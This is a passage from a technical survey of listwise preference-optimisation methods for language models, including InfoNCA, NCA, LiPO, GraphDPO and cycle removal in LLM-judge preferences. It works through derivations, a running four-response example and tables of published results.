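Packing can increase attention computation when responses are long, as they are for models that write out their reasoning. By Cho's formula, packing four responses of equal length saves attention computation only if each is less than half as long as the prompt. The formula assumes that the program computes attention between the responses and then discards it. Wang and Hegde's version skips most of that computation. Developers with long responses can also skip packing and still train on all six pairs while processing each of the four responses only once.

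## InfoNCA and LiPO: training on all the scored responses to a prompt

A squared loss on all six pairs from four scored responses is equivalent to a joint loss over the group. InfoNCA and LiPO, two methods from early 2024, work with the whole group from the start. InfoNCA turns the scores into a probability for each response and trains the policy to match those probabilities. LiPO borrows losses that search engines use to rank documents. A softmax loss much like InfoNCA's did badly in LiPO's experiments.

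### InfoNCA turns scores into soft labels

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive InfoNCA from a guessing game. Someone shows you $K$ responses to a prompt. One comes from the optimal policy $\pi^*$, the others come from the reference policy, and you have to say which is which. If response $k$ is the one from $\pi^*$, the probability of seeing this group is

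$$\pi^*(y_k \mid x)\prod_{j \neq k}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x) = \frac{\pi^*(y_k \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k \mid x)}\prod_{j=1}^{K}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x)$$

The product on the right is the same for every $k$, so only the ratio in front of it matters. For the optimal policy, that ratio is $e^{r(x,y_k)/\alpha}/Z(x)$, where $\alpha$ is the coefficient on the KL penalty. The normalising constant cancels when we compare the responses, which leaves the softmax of the scores:

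$$p_k = \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{r(x,y_j)/\alpha}}$$

The policy in training implies its own answer to the game, the softmax of its implicit rewards $a_1, \dots, a_K$. InfoNCA uses the $p_k$ as soft labels and trains the policy's answer to match them by cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$, so the responses come from an existing dataset. Each training step changes $\log \pi(y_k \mid x)$ in proportion to $p_k$ minus the policy's current softmax probability for that response. The updates stop when these probabilities match for every response, which happens when every implicit gap equals the score gap divided by $\alpha$.

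The temperature $\alpha$ decides how much of the score information survives. For responses A to D, with scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.5 and -1.0, the labels are:

| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 39.1% | 10.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a temperature of 1, the first step pushes A and B up and C and D down. At 0.01, it pushes only A up, and pushes B down as strongly as D.

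InfoNCA reduces to DPO when there are two responses and the temperature approaches zero, because the winner's label becomes 1 and the loss becomes $-\log \sigma(a_w - a_l)$. When $\eta = 1/\alpha$, InfoNCA also matches NVIDIA's multi-response RPO with the backward KL, for any number of responses. The two losses differ only by the entropy of the labels, which doesn't depend on the policy.

If the policy can't fit every score gap, InfoNCA trades off the errors differently from the squared loss, as RPO's backward KL does for single pairs. Near the solution, InfoNCA weights an error in the gap between two responses by the product of their labels. At a temperature of 1, an error in the gap between A and B therefore adds over 70 times as much to the loss as an equal error in the gap between C and D.

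### NCA sets a level for each response

InfoNCA fixes only the gaps, so every response in the group can become less probable together, as with DPO. Chen and colleagues' second method, NCA, changes the game. You now see a single response, which came from either $\pi^*$ or the reference policy with equal chance, and have to guess its source. The resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[p_k \log \sigma(a_k) + \frac{1}{K}\log \sigma(-a_k)\Big]$$

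The first term raises each implicit reward and the second lowers it. They balance at the target $a_k = \log(K p_k)$. For A to D, the targets are 0.65, 0.45, -0.85 and -2.35. These are the implicit rewards of the optimal policy in the first section, where these four were the only possible responses. The best response always has a label of at least $1/K$, so its target is never below zero. A policy that moved nearly all the probability to gibberish would have a high NCA loss.

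NCA's first training step is the same as InfoNCA's at half the strength, and the two methods differ only later. Suppose that training on a pair with all-or-nothing labels has lowered both implicit rewards, to -1 for the winner and -4 for the loser. Because the gap is already 3, DPO pushes the two apart with a weight of only 0.05. NCA pushes the winner up with a weight of 0.60 and barely moves the loser.

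NCA's weakness is that it estimates the normalising constant from the few responses in the group. If all four were much better than the reference policy's usual responses, the optimal policy would make all four more probable. NCA would still make the weaker ones less probable, because the labels sum to one and can't all exceed $1/K$.

### What InfoNCA and NCA achieved

Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four rated responses each. People also compared the models' MT-bench answers with those of the DPO model in the second row.

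| Method | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.45 | 85.20% | not tested |
| DPO, best against a random other | 7.34 | 90.60% | 50.0% |
| DPO, best against each of the other three | 7.22 | 91.60% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31% | 59.4% |

InfoNCA scores best on both benchmarks, but by small margins. The percentages from the human evaluation are all consistent with a total of 160 judgements, which would give each a standard error of about 4 points. InfoNCA also stayed slightly closer to the reference policy than DPO did, with a KL divergence of 0.47 against 0.53.

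The gains probably came more from the extra responses than from the size of the rating gaps, though Chen and colleagues attribute them to using all the information in the ratings. At their default temperature of 0.01, a rating advantage of half a point makes a response's label $e^{50}$ times as large. The labels then identify only the highest-rated response, and InfoNCA compares it with the other three, as in the third row of the table. With the best response fixed and the same settings throughout, InfoNCA's MT-bench score rose from 7.38 with two responses to 7.59 with three and 7.63 with four.

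The clearest result was for NCA trained on pairs without scores. Chen and colleagues trained two models on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems with right and wrong solutions, and averaged their accuracy over tests of reasoning, maths and code.

| Model | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

DPO made the preferred solutions less probable, while NCA made them more probable. This supports the idea that likelihood displacement is harmful when the preferred response is the right answer. But both methods used a beta of 0.1, and DPO might have done better with a value chosen for it.

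### LiPO treats alignment as a ranking problem

A search engine scores each document's relevance to a query and sorts the documents by score. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt as the query, the responses as documents and the implicit rewards as relevance scores, so any loss from the field of learning to rank can train a language model. (Tianqi Liu, the first author, is not the Liu who led the work on ordinal feedback.)

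One candidate is the Plackett-Luce loss, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to whole rankings. It builds a ranking by picking the best response from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_{j \geq k} e^{a_j}}$$

Rafailov and colleagues had derived the Plackett-Luce version of DPO but had not tested it. The $k = 1$ term of its loss is the InfoNCA loss with a label of 100% for the winner, so InfoNCA at its default temperature uses even less of the ranking than Plackett-Luce does.

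The Plackett-Luce loss depends only on the order of the responses, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, it treats labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Like the DPO loss, it has no finite optimum when the reward model supplies the order. The table shows how strongly the first training step pushes each response up or down.

| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all six pairs | 1.50 | 0.50 | -0.50 | -1.50 |
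| Plackett-Luce | 0.75 | 0.42 | -0.08 | -1.08 |
| InfoNCA, temperature 1 | 0.23 | 0.14 | -0.14 | -0.23 |
| InfoNCA, temperature 0.01 | 0.75 | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.25 |

A forced order is a particular problem when responses are nearly tied. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds a second Plackett-Luce term for the least favourable ranking. The paper proves that this ranking is always the policy's current ranking in reverse, so it can be found with one sort instead of by checking every ordering, of which there are 40,320 for eight responses. In their experiments, the extra term largely preserved performance with clean labels and improved it with noisy ones.

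### The LiPO-λ weights

Liu and colleagues' preferred loss, LiPO-λ, keeps DPO's loss on every pair and multiplies each by a weight:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|G_i - G_j\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{D(\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{D(\tau_j)}\right|, \qquad G_i = 2^{\psi_i} - 1, \qquad D(\tau) = \log(1 + \tau)$$

Here $\psi_i$ is a quality label between 0 and 1, and $\tau_i$ is the response's rank under the policy's implicit rewards. The first factor therefore depends on the scores and the second on the policy's current ranking.

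The weight comes from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of how well search results are ranked. DCG adds up $G_i/D(\tau_i)$ over the list, so a good item adds more to the total when it is nearer the top. $\Delta_{ij}$ is how much DCG would change if the two responses swapped places.

Liu and colleagues set each label to the response's average chance of beating a response in the group, counting itself as a 50% chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A to D get labels of 0.70, 0.67, 0.43 and 0.20. With base-2 logarithms, the pairs have these weights:

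| Pair | Policy ranks A, B, C, D | Policy ranks D, B, C, A |
|---|---|---|
| A-B | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| B-C | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| C-D | 0.014 | 0.100 |
| A-C | 0.142 | 0.020 |
| B-D | 0.089 | 0.164 |
| A-D | 0.276 | 0.276 |

When the policy ranks the responses correctly, the pair A-D has about 19 times the weight of A-B. If the policy wrongly ranks D first, the weight on C-D rises sevenfold, because ranking a bad response first lowers DCG the most.

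These weights change how quickly training separates each pair, but they don't set a target for the implicit gap. LiPO-λ therefore uses the scores much as the weighting methods for single pairs do, except that its weights also depend on how the policy ranks the responses. Its labels don't have to come from a reward model. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of loss to four responses, a good and a bad one in each of two languages (English and one other), and bases the labels on both quality and language.

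### LiPO's results

Liu and colleagues used T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model that was already old in 2024. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from the starting model, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair. The table gives win rates against each dataset's reference text, as judged by the same reward model and, separately, by PaLM 2. Most of the 95% confidence intervals are about ±1 point.

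| Loss | Reddit summaries, reward model | Reddit summaries, PaLM 2 | Anthropic dialogue, reward model | Anthropic dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 75.4% | 58.6% | 73.2% | 28.9% |
| DPO, all pairs | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

Plackett-Luce did no better than DPO trained on all pairs, and the softmax loss did much worse. LiPO-λ did best, by 1 to 3 points, and kept improving as the number of responses per prompt grew, while the other losses benefited less reliably.

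Human raters preferred LiPO-λ by a wider margin. On the Reddit summaries, they chose it as the best of three 40% of the time, against 19% for DPO and 16% for Plackett-Luce. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 27%, 25% and 19%, so its lead over DPO fell to two percentage points.

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) ran a similar comparison in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, with eight responses per prompt and newer models. Their method, OPO, trains directly on a smooth approximation of DCG. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates against each starting model.

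| Loss | Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 57.95% | 74.75% |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 58.74% | 86.69% |
| DPO, all pairs | 57.23% | 82.79% |
| Plackett-Luce | 57.05% | 83.46% |
| LiPO-λ weights | 58.72% | 86.13% |
| OPO | 61.64% | 87.54% |

Plackett-Luce again performs about as well as DPO on all pairs. On Mistral-7B, using more than two responses helps a lot, but comparing only the best response with the others works as well as any weighting of all the pairs. OPO leads there by less than a point. Making OPO's approximation of DCG more accurate tended to make the model worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the exact measure changes in steps, so its gradient is often zero.

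### Is LiPO's softmax result compatible with InfoNCA's?

Liu and colleagues present their softmax loss as the one Chen and colleagues used, and say it failed because it suits sparse labels, such as clicks on search results. But the two groups computed the labels differently. InfoNCA divides the scores by the temperature and then exponentiates them. Liu and colleagues' formula divides each quality label by the total, with no exponential or temperature. In the running example, their formula gives labels of 35.2%, 33.5%, 21.4% and 9.8% for A to D.

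These labels set a target of 1.3 for the implicit gap between A and D. InfoNCA's target is 3.0 at a temperature of 1 and 300 at the default of 0.01. The flat labels barely distinguish A from B and train the policy to keep giving C a sizeable share. DPO and Plackett-Luce don't limit the gap in this way, and policies did better in the evaluation the further they moved towards high scores.

The results are compatible, because the softmax loss that failed used very soft labels, while the one that worked used labels that were almost all-or-nothing. Liu and colleagues' explanation may even be right, since InfoNCA's labels are sparse at its default temperature. Neither paper shows that matching the score gaps helps. In NVIDIA's comparison, which tuned the equivalent of the temperature, a softmax over four responses had no clear benefit.

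Chen and colleagues found that DPO on all pairs was no better than DPO on one pair per prompt, whereas Liu and colleagues found that the extra pairs helped. This may be because Chen and colleagues used four responses per prompt from different models, while Liu and colleagues used eight from the model they were training.

### Listwise Policy Optimization uses fresh samples

*Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same softmax target to reinforcement learning. Its method, LPO, trains models on problems with checkable answers, where the reward is usually 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. In each round the current policy generates a group of responses, and the target for the group is the softmax of their rewards divided by a temperature. Training then fits the softmax of the policy's implicit rewards to that target, measuring those rewards relative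 to the policy that sampled the responses. One version of LPO uses the same KL divergence as InfoNCA, and another reverses it. LPO and REBEL are roughly the online counterparts of InfoNCA and distillation, respectively.

Qu and colleagues show that GRPO and its relatives already take a first step towards such a target, with a temperature that depends on how they rescale the rewards. Suppose one of four responses is correct:

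| Baseline | Temperature | Target for the correct response | Target for each wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 1 | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| GRPO | Standard deviation of the rewards, 0.43 | 77.0% | 7.7% |
| MaxRL | Mean of the rewards, 0.25 | 94.8% | 1.7% |

The baselines' updates approximate this only while the policy is close to the one that generated the responses. LPO's updates, like REBEL's, shrink as the policy approaches its target. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) makes a smaller change, keeping the usual update but weighting each response by $K p_k - 1$, which is $K$ times the weight it gets in InfoNCA's first step.

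Qu and colleagues compared LPO with each baseline at the same temperature, making 15 comparisons across logic, maths, programming and geometry. Both versions of LPO had higher average accuracy than the baseline in 13 of them. The version with InfoNCA's divergence was more likely than the baseline to get at least one of several attempts right in all 15 comparisons, and the reversed version was more likely to in 11. The gains were consistent, but these counts don't measure their size.

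They also tested the target without the shared softmax, raising each response's log-probability in proportion to its target, and performance dropped severely. That loss raises the log-probability of every response in the group, including the wrong ones, whereas with the softmax, increasing one response's share reduces the total share left for the others.

These results don't settle whether score gaps matter, because rewards of 0 and 1 only distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. On the first training step, the temperature therefore changes only each prompt's weight.

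### DDO-RM moves the target with the policy

In *DDO-RM*, Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) work with a fixed set of responses and a learned reward model. The target for each response is proportional to

$$p_k\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y_k)/\tau}$$

where $p_k$ is the current policy's own softmax probability for the response, based on its average log-probability per token. Training fits the policy to this target by cross-entropy.

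DDO-RM's loss has no reference policy, and each step computes a new target from the latest policy. When the policy reaches one target, the next shifts further towards the higher-scoring responses, as in successive rounds of REBEL. Unless training stops, the highest-scoring response eventually gets all the probability among the scored responses, so DDO-RM does not converge to a finite solution on a fixed dataset.

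Zhang and colleagues tested DDO-RM on Pythia-410M with only two responses per prompt. They measured how often the trained policy gave the preferred response in a held-out pair the higher average log-probability per token. Averaged over three runs, DDO-RM did this for 56.0% of pairs and DPO for 52.4%, where guessing would give 50%. DDO-RM trains this score directly, while DPO doesn't and also had no access to the reward model. The test involved no generated text. They call the result preliminary and name PPO with the same reward model as the fairer baseline.

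### A listwise loss for image generators

The best evidence on what the scores contribute comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, measure a diffusion model's implicit reward for an image by how much better it removes noise from that image than the reference model does. Their method, Diffusion LAIR, subtracts $1/K$ from each softmax label $p_k$ to get a weight $w_k$, and minimises

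$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k a_k + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k^2$$

The first term raises the implicit rewards of good images and lowers those of bad ones, and the second keeps all the rewards close to zero. The minimum is at $a_k = K w_k/(2\lambda)$, so each image's implicit reward has a finite target.

Wang and colleagues say that this preserves the reward gaps, but that is only loosely true. With the temperature and $\lambda$ both set to 1, the targets for A to D are 0.46, 0.28, -0.29 and -0.45. The targets for C and D are 0.17 apart, the same as those for A and B, although the scores differ by 1.5 for C and D and by 0.2 for A and B. LAIR fits the softmax labels themselves, which shrinks the gaps between low-scoring responses. InfoNCA fits the logarithms of the labels, which restores the original gaps.

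They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL on existing images, grouped by prompt and scored in advance by the reward model PickScore. GenEval tests whether images contain the requested objects in the requested colours and numbers.

| Model | Before | Diffusion-DPO | Best other baseline | LAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 42.4 | 43.3 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| SDXL | 55.1 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 59.2 |

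They then removed parts of the score information and retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5. ImageReward is a reward model that was not used in training.

| Information in the labels | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 21.24 | 0.17 |
| Order only, evenly spaced | 21.73 | 0.58 |
| Winner only | 21.94 | 0.78 |
| Full scores | 21.99 | 0.81 |

Labels that identified only the winning image gave over 90% of the improvement on both measures. The full scores added a little more, and also did better than winner-only labels on Wang and colleagues' three other measures. The order alone did worse than the winner alone, even though it contains more information. The order-only scores were evenly spaced, which also changes how strongly the softmax favours the top image, so the worse result probably has more to do with how much the winner was emphasised than with any harm from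 knowing the order.

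## GraphDPO: training on the whole ordering, with ties

The Plackett-Luce loss from the previous section needs a strict ranking, so developers have to put equally good responses in some order. Such ties are common when a program checks answers for correctness. If five of eight solutions to a maths problem are right, the check gives no reason to rank one of the five above another. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, proposed GraphDPO, which only compares responses of different quality. (Ning Liu of Amazon, the first author, is not the Liu who led the work on LiPO.)

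### Comparing each response with everything worse

GraphDPO sorts the responses to a prompt into classes by quality, with equally good responses in the same class. It then builds a graph with an arrow from each response to every response in a worse class. Responses in the same class have no arrow between them.

Write $a_i$ for the implicit reward of response $i$, and $W(i)$ for the set of responses in worse classes. The loss for response $i$ is

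$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{a_i}}{e^{a_i} + \sum_{j \in W(i)} e^{a_j}}$$

This is a softmax loss for picking response $i$ from a set that contains only $i$ and the responses it beats. GraphDPO averages this loss over all the responses that beat at least one other. With two responses and no tie, only the winner contributes a term. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{a_w}$ turns that term into $-\log \sigma(a_w - a_l)$, the DPO loss.

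The computation needed for the loss grows linearly with the number of responses, because all members of a class beat the same responses. The program adds up $e^{a_j}$ within each class, then keeps a running total from the worst class upwards to get the sum needed for each class. Computing each response's loss then takes one more step.

This shortcut saves little in practice because running the language model takes nearly all the computation. Liu and colleagues therefore used a simpler, quadratic version in their experiments.

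### The running example with and without a tie

Suppose A, B, C and D have four distinct ranks. A competes with B, C and D, B competes with C and D, and C competes with D. These are exactly the terms of the Plackett-Luce loss, so GraphDPO is the same loss divided by three.

If A and B tie, each competes only with C and D. The table shows how strongly the first training step pushes each response up or down, with values multiplied by three to match the Plackett-Luce figures in the previous section.

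| Ordering | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four distinct ranks | 0.75 | 0.42 | -0.08 | -1.08 |
| A and B tied | 0.67 | 0.67 | -0.17 | -1.17 |

With the tie, the first step no longer separates A from B. Later steps tend to bring their implicit rewards closer together, although no term in the loss compares the two directly. The loss compares each of them with the same other responses, so whichever has the lower implicit reward gets the stronger push upwards.

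### When does a small score gap count as a tie?

In the GraphDPO code, responses tie only if their scores are exactly equal. This works when the score only marks a response right or wrong, or is the fraction of tests a program passes. But a reward model gives decimal scores, so two different responses almost never tie. Every class then contains a single response, and GraphDPO becomes Plackett-Luce. In the LiPO and OPO experiments, Plackett-Luce did about as well as DPO on all pairs.

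Developers with a reward model must therefore decide how small a gap counts as a tie. A fixed threshold doesn't produce consistent classes. With a threshold of 0.3, A (2.0) ties with B (1.8), and B ties with a response that scores 1.6, but A beats that response. GraphDPO's loss can still handle this because it works on any graph without cycles, but the linear-time shortcut no longer applies. Rounding scores to the nearest half does give consistent classes, but the boundaries are arbitrary. A and B both round to 2.0, while a response that scores 1.7 rounds to 1.5, even though it is closer to B than A is.

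Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, put the threshold into the preference model instead. One of their two losses uses a 1967 model by Rao and Kupper, in which a judge declares a tie unless the perceived difference exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. For a pair with implicit gap $h$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(h-\alpha)$ if one response wins, which is the ODPO loss with a fixed offset. If the pair ties, the loss is, up to a constant,

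$$-\log\sigma(h-\alpha) - \log\sigma(-h-\alpha)$$

This is lowest at $h = 0$, so a tied pair pulls the implicit gap towards zero. To test the idea on translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and treated the two with the closest scores as tied. Adding these pairs made the translations worse with ordinary DPO but not with the new losses, which also kept the policy closer to the reference.

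### Placing a verified answer at the top

Some datasets include a correct solution to each problem. GraphDPO can add this solution to the group, where it ranks above every worse response. It ties with any correct responses from the policy, so it doesn't push their probability down. Adding the solution is most useful when all the policy's responses are wrong. Eight wrong responses form a single class with no arrows, so they provide no training signal unless the group also contains a verified solution.

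Liu and colleagues reduce the weight on the verified answer's loss linearly from 2.5 to 1 during training. They reason that the policy needs more help early on, when few of its own responses are correct. For other group sizes, they suggest a starting weight between a quarter and a third of the number of responses.

This weight means different things in the published formula and the code. In the formula, the verified answer's loss initially counts 2.5 times as much as the average loss over all the other responses. In the code, it initially counts 2.5 times as much as the loss of one other response, and the total is then divided by the sum of the weights. If every sampled response is wrong, only the verified answer has a loss, so the division cancels its weight and the schedule has no effect on these prompts, where the policy needs the most help.

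### Results on maths and programming

Liu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models online, with eight new responses to each prompt. They used the Thinking version for GSM8K (school maths) and MATH (competition maths), where a response is either right or wrong. They used the Instruct version for APPS, a set of programming problems, and scored each program by the fraction of hidden tests it passed.

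The DPO baseline used the best and worst of the eight responses. PRO applies the Plackett-Luce loss to a strict ranking, and SWEPO contrasts weighted groups of good and bad responses. The table shows accuracy on the first two benchmarks and the test pass rate on APPS, in per cent.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.9 | 32.8 | 44.2 |
| Imitating the verified answers | 84.2 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
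| GRPO | 85.6 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| PRO | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| SWEPO | 91.3 | 85.0 | 67.4 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |
| GraphDPO with verified answers | 92.8 | 88.9 | 73.8 |

GraphDPO did best on all three benchmarks, with standard deviations between runs of at most 0.7 points. The starting score on MATH-500 is very low for this model, probably because responses were limited to 2,000 tokens. Some of the improvement under every method may come from learning to finish within that limit.

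### Did the gain come from the graph?

The table below splits GraphDPO's advantage over DPO into three steps, in percentage points.

| Change | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking of all eight responses (DPO to PRO) | +1.8 | -0.4 | +0.5 |
| Allowing ties (PRO to GraphDPO) | +3.6 | +5.1 | +4.1 |
| Adding verified answers | +0.3 | +1.5 | +0.8 |

Verified answers explain little of GraphDPO's advantage when there are eight responses. They matter more in small groups, raising GSM8K accuracy from 88.8% to 91.8% with two responses. Liu and colleagues also added the verified answers to PRO, and its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 88.3%.

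Much of the gain from allowing ties may come simply from not training on arbitrary preferences. With two responses, PRO and GraphDPO have the same loss when one response is right and the other wrong. When both are right or both are wrong, PRO still trains on an arbitrary order, while GraphDPO skips the pair. That difference alone gave GraphDPO a lead of 2.1 points on GSM8K, over half of its 3.7-point lead with eight responses. (These comparisons used one run per setting.)

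With two responses and no verified answer, GraphDPO is the same as DPO without the tied pairs. This version still beat the DPO baseline, which could choose its pair from eight responses. The baseline may have done worse because its training included tied pairs or because its settings were less suitable. A fairer baseline would be DPO on every pair with different scores, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

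GSM8K and MATH also can't show the benefit of a full ordering, because right-or-wrong scores produce at most two classes. APPS allows up to 11, but in a sample of 400 prompts, the starting model's eight responses fell into three or more classes for only 18% of prompts. For over half of the prompts, all eight responses fell into the same class.

Liu and colleagues found that the improvement over the starting model was larger on APPS prompts with more classes, which they attribute to the richer graph. The pass rate rose by 16.8 points for prompts they list as having two classes, 25.9 for three and 36.2 for four or more. But the two-class group contains 329 of the 400 prompts, so it must include those with only one class. Some of these may have been too easy or too hard for any method to improve much. The breakdown also leaves out other training methods, so DPO might show the same pattern.

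### What GraphDPO discards

Like the Plackett-Luce loss, GraphDPO's loss ignores the size of the score gaps and has no finite optimum. The separate KL penalty fades to zero during training.

Liu and colleagues suggest using weighted arrows for uncertain comparisons. Each worse response's term in the loss would get a weight between 0 and 1. A reward model could supply these weights, for example as twice the Bradley-Terry probability minus 1. This gives 0.10 for A-B and 0.91 for A-D, so B would barely compete with A. The first training step would push A up by 0.62 and B by 0.56, close to the result for a tie. Developers also wouldn't need to choose a threshold. But Liu and colleagues did not test weighted graphs, and all their experiments used correctness checks rather than a learned reward model or human preferences.

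### Removing cycles from a judge's preferences

GraphDPO also requires that the preferences contain no cycles. A reward model that scores each response separately can't produce one, since if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A also scores higher than C. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) puts it, a single score "forces the aggregate relation into a transitive ranking". An AI judge that compares two responses at a time can produce a cycle by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

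*TAME* (2026) gives an example with three responses rated on three criteria:

| Response | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the response that is better on most criteria wins, Y beats X, Z beats Y and X beats Z. All three have an average rating of 0.6, so a reward model that averaged the criteria would score them as tied.

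Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, found cycles in 5% to 9% of groups of four responses, depending on the judge. Cycles are generally more common when the models being compared are closer in quality, according to *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). To remove them, Boyin Liu and colleagues developed a method called Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR):

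1. A judge compares every pair of responses. Each win becomes an arrow, and a tie leaves no arrow.
2. An algorithm ranks the responses. It repeatedly moves unbeaten responses to the front and responses without a win to the back. If there are none of either, it next places the response with the most wins minus losses.
3. The algorithm deletes every arrow that contradicts this ranking.
4. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

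Suppose the judge agrees with the scores of A to D except that it prefers D to A. The rewards (wins minus losses) are then 1 for A and B and -1 for C and D. Every cycle includes the arrow from D to A, and deleting it changes the rewards to 2, 1, -1 and -2, which restores the order given by the scores. But the algorithm is approximate. Because A and B start with equal rewards, it may place B first, and it then deletes two arrows, at least one of them correct.

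In simulations with 8 to 12 responses and random errors, 85% of the deleted arrows were errors, compared with 20% of all arrows. Smaller groups provide less evidence. For example, if A, B and C form a cycle and all beat D, the graph isn't enough to identify the wrong verdict.

Boyin Liu and colleagues used the rewards to train Qwen3-14B with GRPO. The model scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard with TCR, 52.5% with the least-squares ranking method of Jiang and colleagues, and 51.6% with plain win rates. The standard deviations are about 1 point over five runs, so removing cycles probably helps slightly, but TCR isn't clearly better than least squares.

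TCR assumes that cycles come mainly from random errors, but some of the errors behind them are systematic. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of news articles in both orders. When a verdict flipped with the order, the judge usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. Among groups of three summaries whose verdicts never flipped, at most 1.7% contained a cycle. This suggests developers could avoid many cycles by comparing responses in both orders and treating flipped verdicts as ties. But this would leave many pairs unranked, since fewer than half of the groups had no flips.

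Other cycles may reflect real trade-offs between criteria, as in the example from *TAME*, and Boyin Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TCR could discard valid preferences. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that judging each criterion separately reduced cycles but didn't eliminate them. Their method, PROSPER, keeps the cycles and trains a policy to compare well with alternatives on its weakest criterion. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's Arena-Hard score from 42.4 to 49.2. A version that used one overall verdict reached 44.2, but the two versions were level on AlpacaEval.

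*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each cycle with a ranking by number of wins, and treats responses with equal wins as tied. In the example where the judge prefers D to A, A and B have two wins each and C and D have one each, so A and B tie above C and D. GraphDPO could train on these classes directly, without anyone having to guess which verdict was wrong. Yu and colleagues used the method only to filter training data for judges. It reduced the share of responses in cycles from 64% to 51%, but agreement with human judges rose by only 0.6 points.

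## GIFT and RAO: matching each response's own score

GraphDPO, like most of the earlier methods, only compares responses to the same prompt, so all of them can become less probable together. A loss that gave each response its own target would prevent this. The formula for the optimal policy supplies the target:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

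A response should therefore become more probable only if its score exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$. In the running example with $\beta = 1$, this threshold is 1.35, so the probabilities of A (2.0) and B (1.8) should rise, while those of C (0.5) and D (-1.0) should fall. A policy that moved nearly all its probability to gibberish would miss the targets for A and B.

The obstacle is that $Z(x)$ no longer cancels. It is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses, and there are too many responses to sum over. Sampling doesn't help much, because a few rare, high-scoring responses dominate the average. With $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of score multiplies a response's contribution by about 22,000. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that if scores follow a standard normal distribution, a usable estimate at this $\beta$ takes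 about $10^{40}$ samples.

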